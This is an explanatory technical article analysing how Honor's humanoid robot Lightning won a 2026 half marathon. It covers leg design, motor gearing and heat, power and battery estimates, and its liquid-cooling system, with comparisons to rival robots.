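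A peak torque of 400 N·m is not unusual. 环球网 reported in 2025 that 星动纪元 gives the same figure for the L7's joint modules, along with a top joint speed of 25 radians per second. The two robots are hard to compare because Honor hasn't published a joint speed for Lightning, and high torque is of little use to a runner if the joint produces it only when turning slowly.

### Where the weight sits

The fastest robots in the 2026 race had "huge hip and knee motors", a lean upper torso, small arms, and very light shins and feet, according to Yanran Ding, a roboticist at the University of Michigan, in Scientific American's *A robot ran a half marathon faster than a human* (2026). 环球网 likewise describes Lightning as having a slender upper body and long legs.

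Larger motors run cooler for the same torque. De explains that, for motors of a given length scale, torque per square root of heat grows with the square root of the motor's mass. A motor with twice the mass therefore gives off about half the heat at the same torque. The hips and knees do most of the work in running, so extra motor mass is most useful there.

The same mass would make the leg harder to swing if it were further down, because a weight's resistance to being swung grows with the square of its distance from the axis. On a straight 0.95 m leg, one kilogram at the end is four times as hard to swing from the hip as one kilogram at the knee, and about 90 times as hard as one kilogram 10 cm from the hip. Designers therefore put heavy motors as high on the leg as they can. Some place the knee motor in the upper thigh and connect it to the knee with a rod or belt, but Honor hasn't described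 how it drives Lightning's knees.

Ding's second reason for light feet is that a runner loses energy every time a foot hits the ground. The foot is still during stance, then has to overtake the body to reach the next foothold. At 3 steps a second, Lightning's foot would travel about 4.6 m through the air in a little over half a second, at an average of nearly 9 m/s. At that speed, each kilogram of the foot carries about 38 joules of kinetic energy. A good controller slows the foot just before it lands, but the energy from any remaining speed relative to the ground becomes heat, noise and vibration at impact. Ding's remedy is to make the distal links, the parts furthest from the body, "as lightweight as possible". A lighter foot also delivers a smaller shock to the gears and screws above it.

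Xu Zhiyuan, who heads motion control at X-Humanoid, the maker of the 2025 winner, made a similar point about the running shoes that some robots wore. He told 环球网 that a lighter footfall reduces the shock to the body and helps a robot run more steadily, faster and for longer. However, a shoe adds mass at the foot, where it hinders the leg most, so it is worth wearing only if the benefit of the cushioning outweighs the effect of the extra mass.

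The legs twist the trunk as one swings forward and the other pushes back, and the arms cancel some of this twist by swinging the opposite way. Ding thinks the fastest robots' arms are just big enough for this "inertial balancing". A racing robot carries nothing, so stronger arms or working hands would only add weight. A factory robot would need both, which is one reason Lightning's proportions wouldn't suit a general-purpose machine.

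Honor used aviation aluminium, bearing steel, glass fibre and polymers in Lightning, according to 环球网, which says the combination solved wear and precision problems in the fast-moving joints. It doesn't say which parts use which material. Typically, aluminium keeps the frame light, hard steel resists wear in gears and bearings, and glass fibre and plastics are used for covers and other lightly loaded parts. Honor has released no wear measurements to support the claim about the joints.

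### The ankle

The ankle is the hardest place to save weight, because any motor there is far from the hip. Many humanoids have ankles that tip the foot up and down and roll it from side to side. A designer can save a motor by leaving out the roll, and can shrink the remaining motor by relying on the knee and hip for most of the push.

Honor may have simplified Lightning's ankle in a similar way, which would fit the light shins and feet that Ding describes. This is a guess, because Honor hasn't disclosed how many motors move each foot or how strong they are.

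A simpler ankle, without sideways roll, would suit a road race better than rough ground. A robot running at 3 steps a second can correct a sideways lean at each step by placing its foot further out. On a slope, though, a stiff foot on such an ankle lands on one edge. The 2026 course had ramps, narrow stretches and several bends of almost 90 degrees, according to 环球网, so a robot with this ankle would have depended heavily on good foot placement.

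Another robot in the race, the 破风者RX from the Chinese company 智身科技, had curved lower legs like the running blades of a Paralympic sprinter. Xu Bo, who leads the company's work on humanoid algorithms, told 环球网 that a spring structure in the leg replaced heavy motors and improved explosive power and endurance. A spring stores some of the energy of landing and returns it at take-off without drawing current. But its stiffness is fixed, so it works best near one speed, and it can't tilt the foot on command.

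### Comparison with Unitree's H1

Unitree's H1, released in 2023, is a useful comparison because Unitree published the figures that Honor has withheld. The figures below come from fbtechnology, a reseller, and Humanoid Hub, a specifications site, which disagree slightly about the H1's height and ankle.

| | Lightning, April 2026 | Unitree H1 |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 169 cm | 176 to 180 cm |
| Mass | not published | about 47 kg |
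| Leg length | 0.95 m (effective) | 0.80 m (thigh plus calf) |
| Joints per leg | not published | 5: three hip, one knee, one ankle |
| Peak knee torque | 400 N·m, if the figure applies to the knee | about 360 N·m |
| Peak hip torque | 400 N·m, if the figure applies to the hip | about 220 N·m |
| Peak ankle torque | not published | about 45 or 59 N·m |
| Speed | 6.97 m/s, race average | 3.3 m/s maximum, "potential" above 5 m/s |

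The H1's leg length excludes the foot below the ankle, and Honor's figure may include it, so the real difference could be less than 15 cm. Lightning still has longer legs than the H1, although it is shorter overall.

Some suspect that Lightning has a simple ankle like the H1's, which has a single joint and only 45 to 59 N·m of torque. Under a push of 1,440 N, an ankle torque of 45 N·m can move the point of support only about 3 cm from the ankle joint. The foot then acts mostly as a base, and the knee and hip do nearly all the pushing.

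The H1's knee produces almost as much torque as Lightning's, and its shorter leg gives it a shorter lever arm. With both leg segments 0.40 m long and the knee bent 40 degrees, the H1's 360 N·m of torque produces a force of about 2,630 N, slightly more than the 2,460 N estimated for Lightning. The H1's force is 5.7 times its weight at 47 kg, and Lightning's would be about 4.2 times its weight at 60 kg. Based on peak knee force alone, the H1 should be able to run at least as fast as Lightning.

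The H1's listed top speed is less than half of Lightning's race average, so something else must explain the gap. Hip torque may be one factor. If Lightning's hips use the 400 N·m module, they have nearly twice the H1's torque for swinging the leg, which De identifies as a main requirement for speed. Differences in control software, in how fast the joints turn under load, and in how long they can work before overheating could also account for part of the gap.

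## Motor gearing, power use and the battery

The gears between Lightning's motors and joints partly determine how fast the joints can move and how long they can work before overheating. Honor has published neither Lightning's gear ratios nor its power consumption, but Avik De has estimated both. He explains the physics in his April newsletter and gives figures in *The Secret to Marathon-Winning Humanoid Robots* (2026), his June article for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum.

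### Torque and heat

The knee's push in stance and the hip's swing of the leg both take torque, which heats the motors. De links torque and heat with the motor constant, K_m, which is the torque τ divided by the square root of the heat Q:

K_m = τ / √Q

The heat is therefore

Q = (τ / K_m)²

The motor constant combines the resistance of the windings with the torque they produce per unit of current, so a designer can compare two motors by a single number. Under the I²R law, a motor with twice the constant gives off a quarter of the heat at the same torque.

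The measurements by Ségas and colleagues imply a motor constant of about 1.4 N·m/√W at the thigh joint of the four-legged Go2. By the previous section's estimate, Lightning's knee heats up about as much as if it exerted a steady 120 N·m. At that torque, the Go2's joint would give off about 7,100 watts of heat, far more than such a small motor could withstand. A running humanoid needs a much higher motor constant at the joint, which a designer can get from a larger motor or more gearing.

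### Why there is a best gear ratio

With a gear ratio of N, the motor supplies only 1/N of the joint's torque. The heat during stance becomes

Q = (τ_joint / (N · K_m))²

Doubling the gear ratio therefore cuts this heat to a quarter. With a ratio of 45, the motor needs to supply only about 9 N·m to produce 400 N·m at the joint, ignoring gear friction.

Raising the gear ratio helps in stance but makes it harder to accelerate the leg in swing. After the foot leaves the ground, the hip has to stop the leg's backward motion, throw the leg forward, and start it moving backward again before the foot lands. The motor's spinning core, the rotor, turns N times as fast as the joint, so the motor has to speed up and slow down its own rotor every time the leg changes direction. De writes that a large reduction makes the output "very sluggish at accelerating".

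Gears multiply the rotor's inertia, as felt at the joint, by the square of the gear ratio. Mobility and Field Robotics' *The Leg That Feels the Ground Through Its Gears* says the rotor feels about 36 times heavier through a 6:1 gear and 10,000 times heavier through a 100:1 gear. At 45:1, the factor is 2,025.

*Motor Physics* (2024) gives an example of how much energy a fast rotor can hold. A wheel turning at 5 radians per second hits a fixed block. If a 10:1 gear links the wheel to a second one that spins ten times as fast, the collision energy rises 50-fold to 150 joules, although the first wheel hits the block at the same speed. With a 100:1 gear, it would be 15,000 joules. A leg motor has to supply its rotor's energy whenever the leg speeds up, and can recover only part of it when the leg slows down.

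A simplified formula combines the two effects:

heat = A / N² + B · N²

Here A depends mainly on the torque in stance, and B on the rotor's inertia and how sharply the leg accelerates. A low ratio makes the first term large, and a high ratio makes the second large. Their sum is smallest where they are equal, at

N = (A / B)^¼

This heat changes little near the best gear ratio. A ratio 10% away from the best one adds only about 2%, while one that is 50% too high adds about 35%. A designer can therefore choose a ratio near the optimum that suits the available gears.

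The motor's top speed, which depends on its windings and the battery voltage, also limits the gear ratio. The L7 humanoid's joints can turn at 25 radians per second. To match that through a 45:1 gear, a motor would have to spin at about 10,700 revolutions per minute. Some motors can't spin that fast, so a designer who needs fast joints may have to accept a lower ratio and more heat.

### De's figures for Lightning

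De judged that Lightning's hip and knee motors have an outer diameter of roughly 110 to 150 mm. He took the remaining properties from a commercial motor of similar size, the ILM115x25 from the German company TQ, because TQ publishes detailed specifications. He then calculated the power needed to run at 7 m/s and to walk at 1.5 m/s with different gear ratios.

| | Running-optimised leg | Walking-optimised leg |
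|---|---|---|
| Best gear ratio | 45:1 | 30:1 |
| Heat in the knee motor when running at 7 m/s | about 150 W | over 300 W |
| Total power when running at 7 m/s | about 400 W | not stated |

The knee figures agree with the square law. Going from 45:1 to 30:1 means the motor has to produce 1.5 times the torque, so its heat should rise by

(45 / 30)² × 150 W ≈ 340 W

The 150 W also seems reasonable given the earlier torque estimate. A knee that gives off 150 W while producing the equivalent of 120 N·m has a motor constant of about 10 N·m/√W at the joint, seven times that of the Go2's thigh. Lightning's larger motors and higher gearing would both raise the constant.

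De calls 400 W "very reasonable" and finds nothing extraordinary in the drivetrain. He thinks the knee's heat is the harder problem, because ordinary air cooling couldn't remove 150 W continuously and Lightning needed its liquid-cooling loop to keep up the pace.

The 45:1 ratio depends heavily on the choice of stand-in motor. In the simplified formula, the best ratio is inversely proportional to the square root of the rotor's inertia. The ILM115x25 is about 115 mm across, near the bottom of De's range. If the rotor is a thin ring, its inertia grows roughly with the cube of its diameter, so a 150 mm motor of the same length would have about 2.2 times the inertia and a best ratio of about 30:1. A wider motor also has a higher motor constant, so it could run at the lower ratio without producing as much heat as the smaller motor would. De's estimate of the motors' width is therefore too imprecise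 to distinguish a ratio of 45:1 from one of 30:1.

KOFON Motion Group, a gear supplier, claims in DirectIndustry's *The 50:26 "Iron Bone" Legend* that it made the modules that drive Lightning's knees and hips. It says they use planetary gears with a "high reduction ratio", but doesn't give the figure. In a planetary gear, a central gear turns several others inside a toothed ring, so many teeth share the load. A single stage usually gives a ratio of no more than about 10:1, so 45:1 would probably need two stages. KOFON describes the gears as steel, with a hard surface to resist wear and a tougher core to absorb the shock of each footfall.

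KOFON's claim conflicts with what an Honor engineer told Yicai, which is that Honor developed the joint module independently. Both could be partly right if KOFON made the gears for a module that Honor designed. But KOFON's page is an advertisement, and it describes the race as fifty minutes of "full-power output", which can't be true of joints that reach their peak torque only briefly in each stride. The page casts some doubt on Honor's account but isn't reliable enough to replace it.

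### Running and walking designs

De also uses the model to explain why better-known robot makers, including Unitree and AgiBot, did worse in the race. They sell robots that mostly walk or stand, so a lower gear ratio and smaller motors suit them. At running speed, such a robot's knees would produce more than twice as much heat as those of a robot geared for running. De mentions reports that Unitree put a backpack of ice on a robot to keep it from overheating, and finds this unsurprising for a robot designed for walking.

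Walking favours a lower gear ratio than running. A walker always has at least one foot on the ground, so its legs never have to stop a fall from the air, and stance torque drops much more than the effort of swinging the legs. In the simplified formula, the shift from 45:1 for running at 7 m/s to 30:1 for walking at 1.5 m/s means that A/B is about five times larger for running.

A robot geared for running wastes power when it walks. Walking takes little torque in stance, so the extra gearing saves little heat there, but the motors still have to accelerate their rotors with every swing of the leg. At 45:1 this produces 2.25 times as much heat as at 30:1. Larger motors also add weight that the robot has to support even when it stands still. De adds that bulky hips and knees are more likely to bump into things in a home or factory.

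The same formula suggests why the wrong ratio would do so much harm in a long race. Running with a walker's 30:1 gears raises the heat that depends on gearing by only about 35% across the leg, but the knee, which bears most of the load in stance, more than doubles its heat. Even a modest loss of overall efficiency can therefore end a robot's race, because the robot has to slow down or stop when its hottest motor reaches the limit.

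De's explanation is physically sound, but he gives no gear ratios for the rival robots. Photographs support one part of it, his observation that Lightning's leg motors are much larger than the H1's. Larger motors would have run cooler even with the same gearing, and Lightning also had liquid cooling, so it is unknown how much of the advantage came from the gear ratio.

### Is 400 watts plausible?

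Lightning's winning time of 50:26 is 3,026 seconds. At a constant 400 W, the race would have taken

400 W × 3,026 s ≈ 1.21 million joules ≈ 336 Wh

A watt-hour (Wh) is the energy that one watt delivers in an hour, and 336 Wh is about what five or six laptop batteries hold.

Engineers compare the efficiency of moving machines and animals by their cost of transport, which is power divided by weight times speed:

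cost of transport = P / (m · g · v)

Here m is mass, g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²) and v is speed. The result has no units, and a lower value means that the machine uses less energy to carry each kilogram over each metre. Lightning's mass is unknown, but its average speed was 6.97 m/s. At 400 W, the range of masses suggested by similar robots gives:

| Assumed mass | Cost of transport at 400 W |
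|---|---|
| 47 kg | 0.12 |
| 60 kg | 0.10 |
| 75 kg | 0.08 |

These values are very low. A human runner burns about one kilocalorie of food energy per kilogram per kilometre, a cost of transport of about 0.43. The Go2, walking at about 1 m/s with a 5 kg load, drew 142 W with the more efficient of the two controllers that Ségas and colleagues measured, which gives a cost of transport of about 0.7.

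If a 60 kg Lightning drew 400 W, it would use about a seventh as much energy per kilogram per metre as the Go2 and a quarter as much as a person. Large machines usually use less by this measure than small ones, and the Go2 walks on bent legs that need torque all the time. Motors also avoid the large energy losses of muscle. Even so, a sevenfold gap suggests that the 400 W figure doesn't include all the power the robot uses.

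Adding up the individual losses supports the same conclusion. If each knee gives off 150 W, the two together account for 300 W, leaving only 100 W for everything else. Some of that 100 W has to lift the robot off the ground at every step. To spend about 0.2 seconds in the air, a 60 kg robot has to leave the ground at about 1 m/s upward, which takes about 28 joules per step, or about 85 W at 3 steps a second. The motors can act as generators on landing and return some of this energy to the battery, but never all of it. What remains of the 100 W has to swing the legs.

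De describes his calculation as a "simple physics model", and several real loads may be missing from it:

- Air resistance. A body the size of a human runner loses roughly 60 to 80 W to drag at 7 m/s.
- Electronics. The computers, lidar and other sensors draw power throughout the race, probably tens of watts and possibly more than 100.
- Cooling. The pump that moves the coolant needs power, as do any fans.
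- Impacts. A high gear ratio adds to the foot-strike losses that Ding described to Scientific American, because the shock of landing also has to change the speed of the heavily geared rotors.
- Friction in the gears, losses in the motor drives, and the swinging of the arms.

Impacts could also change De's choice of gear ratio. The energy that a rotor can lose in a collision grows with the square of the ratio, as the swing term in the formula does. Leaving impacts out of the model would therefore make the calculated ratio slightly too high.

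Adding just air resistance and electronics would bring the total to roughly 600 W, which still leaves out impacts, friction and the pump. The estimate for the knees could be too high, since they produced less than 150 W each if Lightning's motors are larger than the ILM115x25. The missing loads probably outweigh this error, so 400 W is best treated as a low estimate of what the battery had to supply. At the Go2's cost of transport, a 60 kg Lightning would have drawn about 2,800 W, which is probably too high because the Go2 is a small walking robot that carries its legs bent.

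### The battery

Honor has not disclosed the battery's capacity, voltage or weight. Live in the Future notes that capacity and energy consumption are missing, but wrongly says Honor has also withheld motor torque. Yang Liang's *荣耀闪电机器人打破400米人类纪录，获马斯克转发点赞* (杨亮, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Honor staff attributed the robot's endurance to technology from the company's Magic phones and said the results would go back into the Magic9. In October, according to 凤凰网's *荣耀闪电机器人首次同框萨维与赵家驹，WIN2系列将搭载同源技术* (2026), Honor named energy supply as one of the technologies behind Lightning's fast, steady running and promised related technology in its WIN2 phones. Neither statement included a battery specification, so they mainly show how Honor markets its phones.

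The best information on the battery comes from Liang Hongjun, a deputy division head at Beijing's economy and information technology bureau. Liang told China Securities Journal after the race that Lightning had changed its battery once, and that one battery could last more than 10 km, compared with 4 or 5 km in 2025.

The two statements about Lightning are consistent, since one battery change means two batteries for 21.1 km, or about 10.5 km each. The 2025 figure is roughly right for Tiangong Ultra, which needed three changes, as ASME also reports, and averaged 5.3 km per battery. It is wrong for Xingzhe-2, which covered the whole course on one battery that year.

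Liang is not a member of Honor's team, and he gave Lightning's maximum motor torque as 600 N·m, the same as Briel's figure, while Honor's engineer gave 400 N·m. The disagreement is only a mild reason to doubt the rest of his account, because a battery change is much easier to observe from the roadside than a motor's torque. But "more than 10 km" may just be half the race distance, and it doesn't show how much charge remained in either battery.

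Each of Lightning's batteries powered it for about 25 minutes of the race, while each of Tiangong Ultra's powered it for about 40 minutes, including stops. Lightning still went farther on each battery because it ran more than three times as fast. Running faster also saves some energy, because the computers and sensors draw power for less time. A constant load of 200 W would use 536 Wh over Tiangong Ultra's 2:40:42 but only 168 Wh over Lightning's 50:26.

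The power estimates and the single battery change give a rough range for the battery's size. The table assumes a 60 kg robot, two equal batteries that each covered half the race, and a pack that stores 200 Wh per kilogram, which is typical for lithium-ion.

| Average power | Basis | Energy for the race | Energy per battery | Weight per battery | Cost of transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 W | De's model | 336 Wh | 168 Wh | 0.8 kg | 0.10 |
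| 600 W | with air resistance and electronics | 504 Wh | 252 Wh | 1.3 kg | 0.15 |
| 1,200 W | twice that, for illustration | 1,009 Wh | 504 Wh | 2.5 kg | 0.29 |
| 2,800 W | the Go2's cost of transport | 2,354 Wh | 1,177 Wh | 5.9 kg | 0.68 |

The real batteries would have to be somewhat larger, because a team wouldn't plan to run them completely flat. They would also have to deliver their charge in less than half an hour, with sharp peaks in power at every step. Cells designed for such high power usually store less energy per kilogram than phone cells, which makes a pack heavier. The range of estimates is too wide to identify the battery. If De's model is close to the truth, a single battery of about 2 kg could have lasted the whole race, and the change that Liang described would be hard to explain. A battery change at around 10 km therefore suggests, though it doesn't prove, that Lightning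 used a good deal more than 400 W.

Lightning could have avoided the battery change by carrying enough charge for the whole distance, but it would have been heavier. If each battery weighed 3 kg, carrying a second one would make a 60 kg robot 5% heavier, so its knees would need about 5% more torque and give off about 10% more heat. The extra weight would remain for the whole race, because an empty battery weighs as much as a full one and the team couldn't remove it without stopping the robot. At Lightning's average speed, a 30-second stop loses about 210 metres, but neither Liang nor Honor has said how long the change took.

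Little is known about how often Lightning's rivals changed batteries in 2026. China Securities Journal reports that X-Humanoid's new version of Tiangong Ultra finished in about 1 hour 15 minutes without human intervention, but the passage is about navigation, so the team may still have changed the battery. The robot was on the course about 50% longer than Lightning, and its computers and sensors would have needed about 50% more energy.

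## Liquid cooling of the motors

If De's estimate is right, each of Lightning's knee motors gave off about 150 W of heat throughout the 50-minute race. According to China Youth Daily, Yan Bin, Honor's chief robot architect, said in July 2026 that a robot's joint modules easily pass 100 °C in sustained running because heat builds up so fast. Yan's team chose liquid cooling after several rounds of discussion and experiment.

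### How the heat gets out

The heat starts in the copper windings, which wrap around the teeth of a steel core. It passes through the windings' insulation into the steel, and from there into the motor's housing. In an air-cooled motor, the housing heats the surrounding air directly. A liquid-cooled motor has channels in or around the housing, and liquid flowing through them picks up the heat. A hose carries the warm liquid to a radiator, where thin metal fins spread the heat over a large area in contact with the air. The cooled liquid then returns to the motor.

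A pump drives this circulation. ICARE's *From the Laboratory to the Marathon Track!* (2026) lists the main parts of a typical robot cooling system as the loop, a very small pump, a radiator and the pipes. ICARE is a clean-energy institute at Huazhong University of Science and Technology.

Lightning carries at least part of its cooling system on its back. At the July event, Yan pointed out the "liquid-cooling backpack" on a figurine of the robot. He didn't list the contents, but they probably include the pump and radiator, because their weight hinders the robot less on the trunk than on a swinging leg.

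### Honor's claims

Honor says that the cooling pipes run into the motors, that each of the four main leg motors has its own loop, and that the motors were still cool after 21 km. An Honor engineer told Yicai that a high-power pump gives the system a "heat transfer flow rate" of more than 4 litres a minute. This is the volume of liquid pumped each minute. The amount of heat removed also depends on how much the liquid warms up in the motors.

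Honor has published no measured temperatures to support these claims. Its product page for the robot doesn't mention cooling, and Yan's 100 °C figure describes the problem his team set out to solve, not a reading from the race. "Cool" could also refer to the outside of a motor, which may be tens of degrees cooler than the windings. Motor controllers commonly record temperatures, so Honor probably has the data. A graph of winding temperature over the 50 minutes would show whether the motors had settled at a safe temperature or were still heating up at the finish.

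### How fast a motor would heat up without cooling

Suppose that a motor weighs 1 kg and needs 400 joules to warm by one degree. This is a little more than the figure for pure copper and a little less than that for steel. If the motor produces 150 W and sheds no heat, the time it takes to warm by 60 degrees is

400 J/°C × 60 °C ÷ 150 W = 160 s

If it lost no heat, a motor that started at 20 °C would reach 80 °C in 2 minutes 40 seconds, after about 1.1 km at Lightning's average speed. Over the whole race it would absorb about 454,000 joules, enough in principle to heat it by more than 1,100 °C. A real motor would lose heat to the air, and its controller would cut the current long before it got that hot.

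Lightning's motors may well be heavier than 1 kg. The knee joint of Unitree's much smaller G1 humanoid weighs about 1 kg, including its gears and electronics, and produces 120 N·m of torque, according to *Deep Dismantling of Unitree G1 Knee Joint Actuator*, a supplier's account of an engineer's teardown. If weight grew in proportion to torque, a 400 N·m joint would weigh about 3.3 kg and take almost nine minutes to warm by 60 degrees, provided the heat spread evenly through it. That is still less than a fifth of the race. The windings would warm faster, because they produce the heat and make up only part of the weight.

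### How much liquid the loops need

If the 4 litres a minute is the total for four loops, each motor gets about 1 litre a minute. A litre of water weighs about 1 kg and takes about 4,190 joules to warm by one degree. The water passing through one motor therefore warms by

150 W × 60 s ÷ 4,190 J/°C ≈ 2.1 °C

Even at half the flow, the liquid would warm by only about 4 degrees. Honor's pump therefore moves plenty of liquid for 150 W per motor, and the 4 litres a minute is a poor measure of how well the system cools. The temperatures in the rest of the path matter more. The following table illustrates them with typical values, because Honor has not published its own.

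| Step | Assumption | Temperature difference |
|---|---|---|
| Windings to housing | 0.2 °C per watt | 30 °C |
| Housing to coolant | 0.03 °C per watt | 5 °C |
| Warming of the coolant | 1 litre of water a minute | 2 °C |
| Coolant to air | radiator sized for this difference | 30 °C |

With the air at 20 °C, the windings would settle at about 87 °C. Doubling the coolant flow would lower that by only a degree or two, plus a little more because the channels would pick up heat better. Halving the thermal resistance between the windings and the housing would lower it by 15 degrees. Engineers reduce this resistance by packing the copper tightly, filling the gaps with a heat-conducting resin, and placing the channels close to the steel core. Honor's claim that the pipes run into the motors is therefore more interesting than the flow rate, but Honor hasn't explained how far in they go.

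The radiator has to pass all the heat to the air. If all four motors gave off 150 W, which is probably too high for the hips, the total would be 600 W. Air moving over a surface might carry off about 50 W per square metre for each degree of difference. With the coolant 30 degrees warmer than the air, the radiator needs

600 W ÷ (50 × 30) = 0.4 m²

That is about the area of six and a half sheets of A4 paper, which closely spaced fins can fit into a block small enough for a backpack. The radiator also needs about 50 litres of air a second to keep the air from warming by more than 10 degrees. At 7 m/s, the robot's own motion could drive that much air through an opening about 8.5 cm square. But a radiator on the back sits in the sheltered air behind the trunk, and its fins slow the flow further, so the robot probably needs fans or ducts.

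Honor couldn't have replaced the radiator with a tank of cold water, because absorbing 600 W for the whole race with a temperature rise of 60 degrees would take more than 7 kg of water.

### The pump

According to ICARE, the pump technology in the winning robot came from the research team of Luo Xiaobing, the institute's Chinese dean. The team transferred the technology to industry in 2023 with the investment firm Casstar, and Huake CoolCore now develops the pumps. Its HD01 pumps can be as small as 30 mm across and weigh less than 100 g.

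A small centrifugal pump has to spin fast because its rotor flings the liquid outwards, and a rotor with half the diameter has to turn twice as fast to produce the same pressure. According to ICARE, the pump spins at more than 20,000 revolutions per minute, three to six times the speed of conventional pumps. Bearings would wear quickly at that speed, so the rotor floats in the liquid without touching any other part. ICARE also states that the pump keeps working through shocks of 500 times the acceleration due to gravity, roughly what a part experiences if it hits the ground at 3 m/s and stops within a millimetre.

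ICARE has an interest in promoting the pump, and it doesn't give the flow rate or the number of pumps in Lightning. Still, a named supplier and a specific product are better evidence than most of the public information about the cooling. They also suggest that Honor did not develop the entire system itself. Du Xiaodi, an Honor engineer, said the company had "largely" developed it in-house, according to Associated Press' *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026). That is consistent with Honor designing the loop and buying the pump.

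It is less clear how one pump would serve four separate loops. The loops could be independent, with four pumps weighing less than 400 g together, or they could be branches that split from a single pump and rejoin at the radiator. Yicai's report mentions only one pump, which suggests branches. Sending the same liquid through all four motors in turn would be simpler, and coolant would reach the last motor only about 1.6 degrees warmer than it reached the first. But the full flow would have to pass through every hose and channel, so the pump would have to produce far more pressure. If the loops were independent, a leak would disable only one of them.

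### Did Lightning cool its knees?

An industry source who studied video of the race saw no cooling at Lightning's knees. This contradicts Honor's claim that it cools all four main leg motors, if those are one hip motor and one knee motor in each leg. The disagreement matters because the knees have the most serious heat problem in De's model.

Honor's more detailed statements don't establish whether the coolant reaches the knees. Yan said that it covers the main hot areas of the joint modules but didn't name the joints. ICARE refers only to joint motors in general. Nobody has published a teardown of Lightning, and no known patent or close-up photograph shows the hoses running to the knees.

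Both accounts could be true if Honor mounted the knee motors high in the thighs and drove the knees through rods or belts. The coolant would then stop near the hip, and no hoses would be visible at the knee. Hoses could also run under the leg's covers or through the middle of a joint. The G1's knee has a hollow central tube for cables, according to the teardown, and a similar tube could hold a thin hose. Race video is poor evidence against hidden hoses, especially with legs moving at 7 m/s or more.

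The knees may also have had no liquid cooling, though cooling them with air alone would have been difficult. A smooth motor housing 130 mm across and 60 mm deep, in the middle of De's range of diameters, has a surface area of about 0.05 m². Air at 7 m/s would remove roughly 35 W per square metre for each degree the housing is hotter than the air. To shed 150 W, the housing would have to be about 85 degrees hotter than the air, with the windings hotter still, which supports De's view that ordinary air cooling wouldn't be enough. But fins that doubled the surface area would reduce the difference to about 42 degrees, and motors larger than the one in De's model could have produced less than 150 W of heat.

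Honor's account is more likely, because a team that had built a liquid-cooling system for the legs had good reason to connect the hottest motors to it, and the video evidence is easy to explain. Honor could settle the question by publishing a photograph of the inside of a leg.

### What liquid cooling costs

A metre of hose with a 6 mm bore holds less than 30 ml, so the hoses for four loops might contain about a quarter of a litre of coolant. With a radiator, fittings and fans, the whole system might weigh 2 kg. That would make a 60 kg robot about 3% heavier and raise the heat in each knee by about 7%, or 10 W, but the system would still remove far more heat than its weight added. The pump needs perhaps 10 to 20 W, which is small compared with the power the motors use.

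Hoses are a bigger mechanical problem because they cross joints that bend with every stride. At 3 steps a second, each leg goes through about 4,500 strides in a half marathon. Caixin reported 3,000 km of testing, which would be about 650,000 strides per leg if one robot had done it all at that stride length. A thinner hose bends more easily, but halving the bore raises the pressure needed for the same flow at least 16-fold. Designers can run the hose close to the joint's axis, where it twists a little instead of folding, or leave a loose loop, which can catch on something.

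Every connection in the cooling loop can leak. Escaping coolant could short-circuit the drive electronics, which sit next to the motor in the joint modules. Even a slow leak can let air into the loop, and a pump that fills with air stops moving liquid. A fall that breaks nothing may still loosen a fitting and cause a liquid-cooled motor to overheat several minutes later, while an air-cooled motor would keep running.

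Adding such a system to a finished robot is difficult. The channels have to run close to the stator, the stationary part that holds the windings, so a designer usually has to redesign the motor housing and its seals. The hoses need paths past the bearings and through the joints, and the backpack needs space and mounting points. The added weight also changes how the robot moves, so its running controller may need retraining. Honor could plan for all of this from the start because it designed Lightning's body for racing, unlike companies that entered robots they already sold.

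### Rivals' cooling in 2026

In the 2026 race, Unitree's H1 relied on ice and refrigerant spray, which absorb heat as the ice melts and the refrigerant evaporates. Ice needs no radiator or pump that could fail, but it runs out. A kilogram that melts and warms to 40 °C absorbs about 500,000 joules. If the H1's knees gave off 300 W each, De's figure for a walking design at running speed, a kilogram would last about 14 minutes, and a 50-minute run would need about 3.6 kg.

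The coolant also has to reach the part that is heating up. Ice in a backpack can cool the electronics or battery nearby, but it does little for a knee unless something carries the heat up to it. Spray reaches the knee directly. A typical refrigerant absorbs about 200,000 joules per kilogram as it evaporates, so 100 g would remove about as much heat as a knee giving off 300 W produces in 67 seconds, if all of the spray hit the knee. However, spraying still cools the motor's housing before its windings. Teams had sprayed their robots in 2025 too.

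Lightning wasn't the only robot with a more permanent system. AMDT Lab, which is developing its own liquid-cooled joints, names Lightning and X-Humanoid's Tiangong among "numerous" robots in the race that used active cooling for their joints. It doesn't describe Tiangong's system, which may not have been a liquid loop. Cooling lets a robot keep up a pace that its legs, motors and controller can already reach, but active cooling alone can't account for Lightning's speed, because Tiangong took about 25 minutes longer.

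### Earlier liquid-cooled robots

Engineers had used liquid cooling in legged robots for more than a decade before Lightning. Around 2010, researchers at the University of Tokyo built a pair of humanoid legs with liquid-cooled motors, which could take much more current than air-cooled motors of the same size. Members of the group founded the company Schaft, whose robot won the 2013 trials of the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a US government contest for disaster-response robots. Another University of Tokyo robot, Kengoro, let water seep through its porous metal frame and evaporate. This resembles the spray on the H1, except that Kengoro carried its own water and released it from inside.

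Nicholas Paine and Luis Sentis added liquid cooling to an existing electric actuator at the University of Texas at Austin, and later helped to found the humanoid maker Apptronik. The university and the company worked on Draco, a two-legged prototype with liquid-cooled joints. Liquid cooling worked in the legs of these machines, but none of them ran a long road race. Honor made the cooling system light and robust enough for 21 km at high speed.

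### Did the technology come from phones?

Du compared Lightning's cooling to that of Honor's phones, and The Next Web describes it as borrowed from the company's smartphone division. But *Robot runner handily beats humans in half-marathon, setting new record* reports that Du called it a custom system, which suggests that Honor at most adapted its phone technology.

Honor's phones show how different the two are. The WIN2, a gaming phone that Honor unveiled in October 2026, has fans. IT之家's *荣耀WIN 2系列手机防水性能公布，内置双风扇支持IPX8+IPX9级防水* (2026) reports that Honor billed it as the industry's first phone with twin-fan cooling, although according to leaks the cheaper model has only one fan. The WIN2 also has a large vapour chamber, according to 快科技's *年度电竞夯机！荣耀WIN2真机首曝* (2026). A vapour chamber is a flat, sealed metal container with a little liquid inside, which evaporates over the hot processor, condenses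 where the chamber is cooler, and seeps back through a fine wick.

Chinese phone makers often market vapour chambers as "liquid cooling", which may be why the robot's cooling is compared to a phone's. Both use a liquid to move heat to a larger surface, but a vapour chamber has no pump, hoses or separate radiator. It is also rigid and works over a few centimetres, so it can't carry heat across a bending hip. Its wick pulls liquid only weakly, and the repeated shocks of running could disturb the flow.

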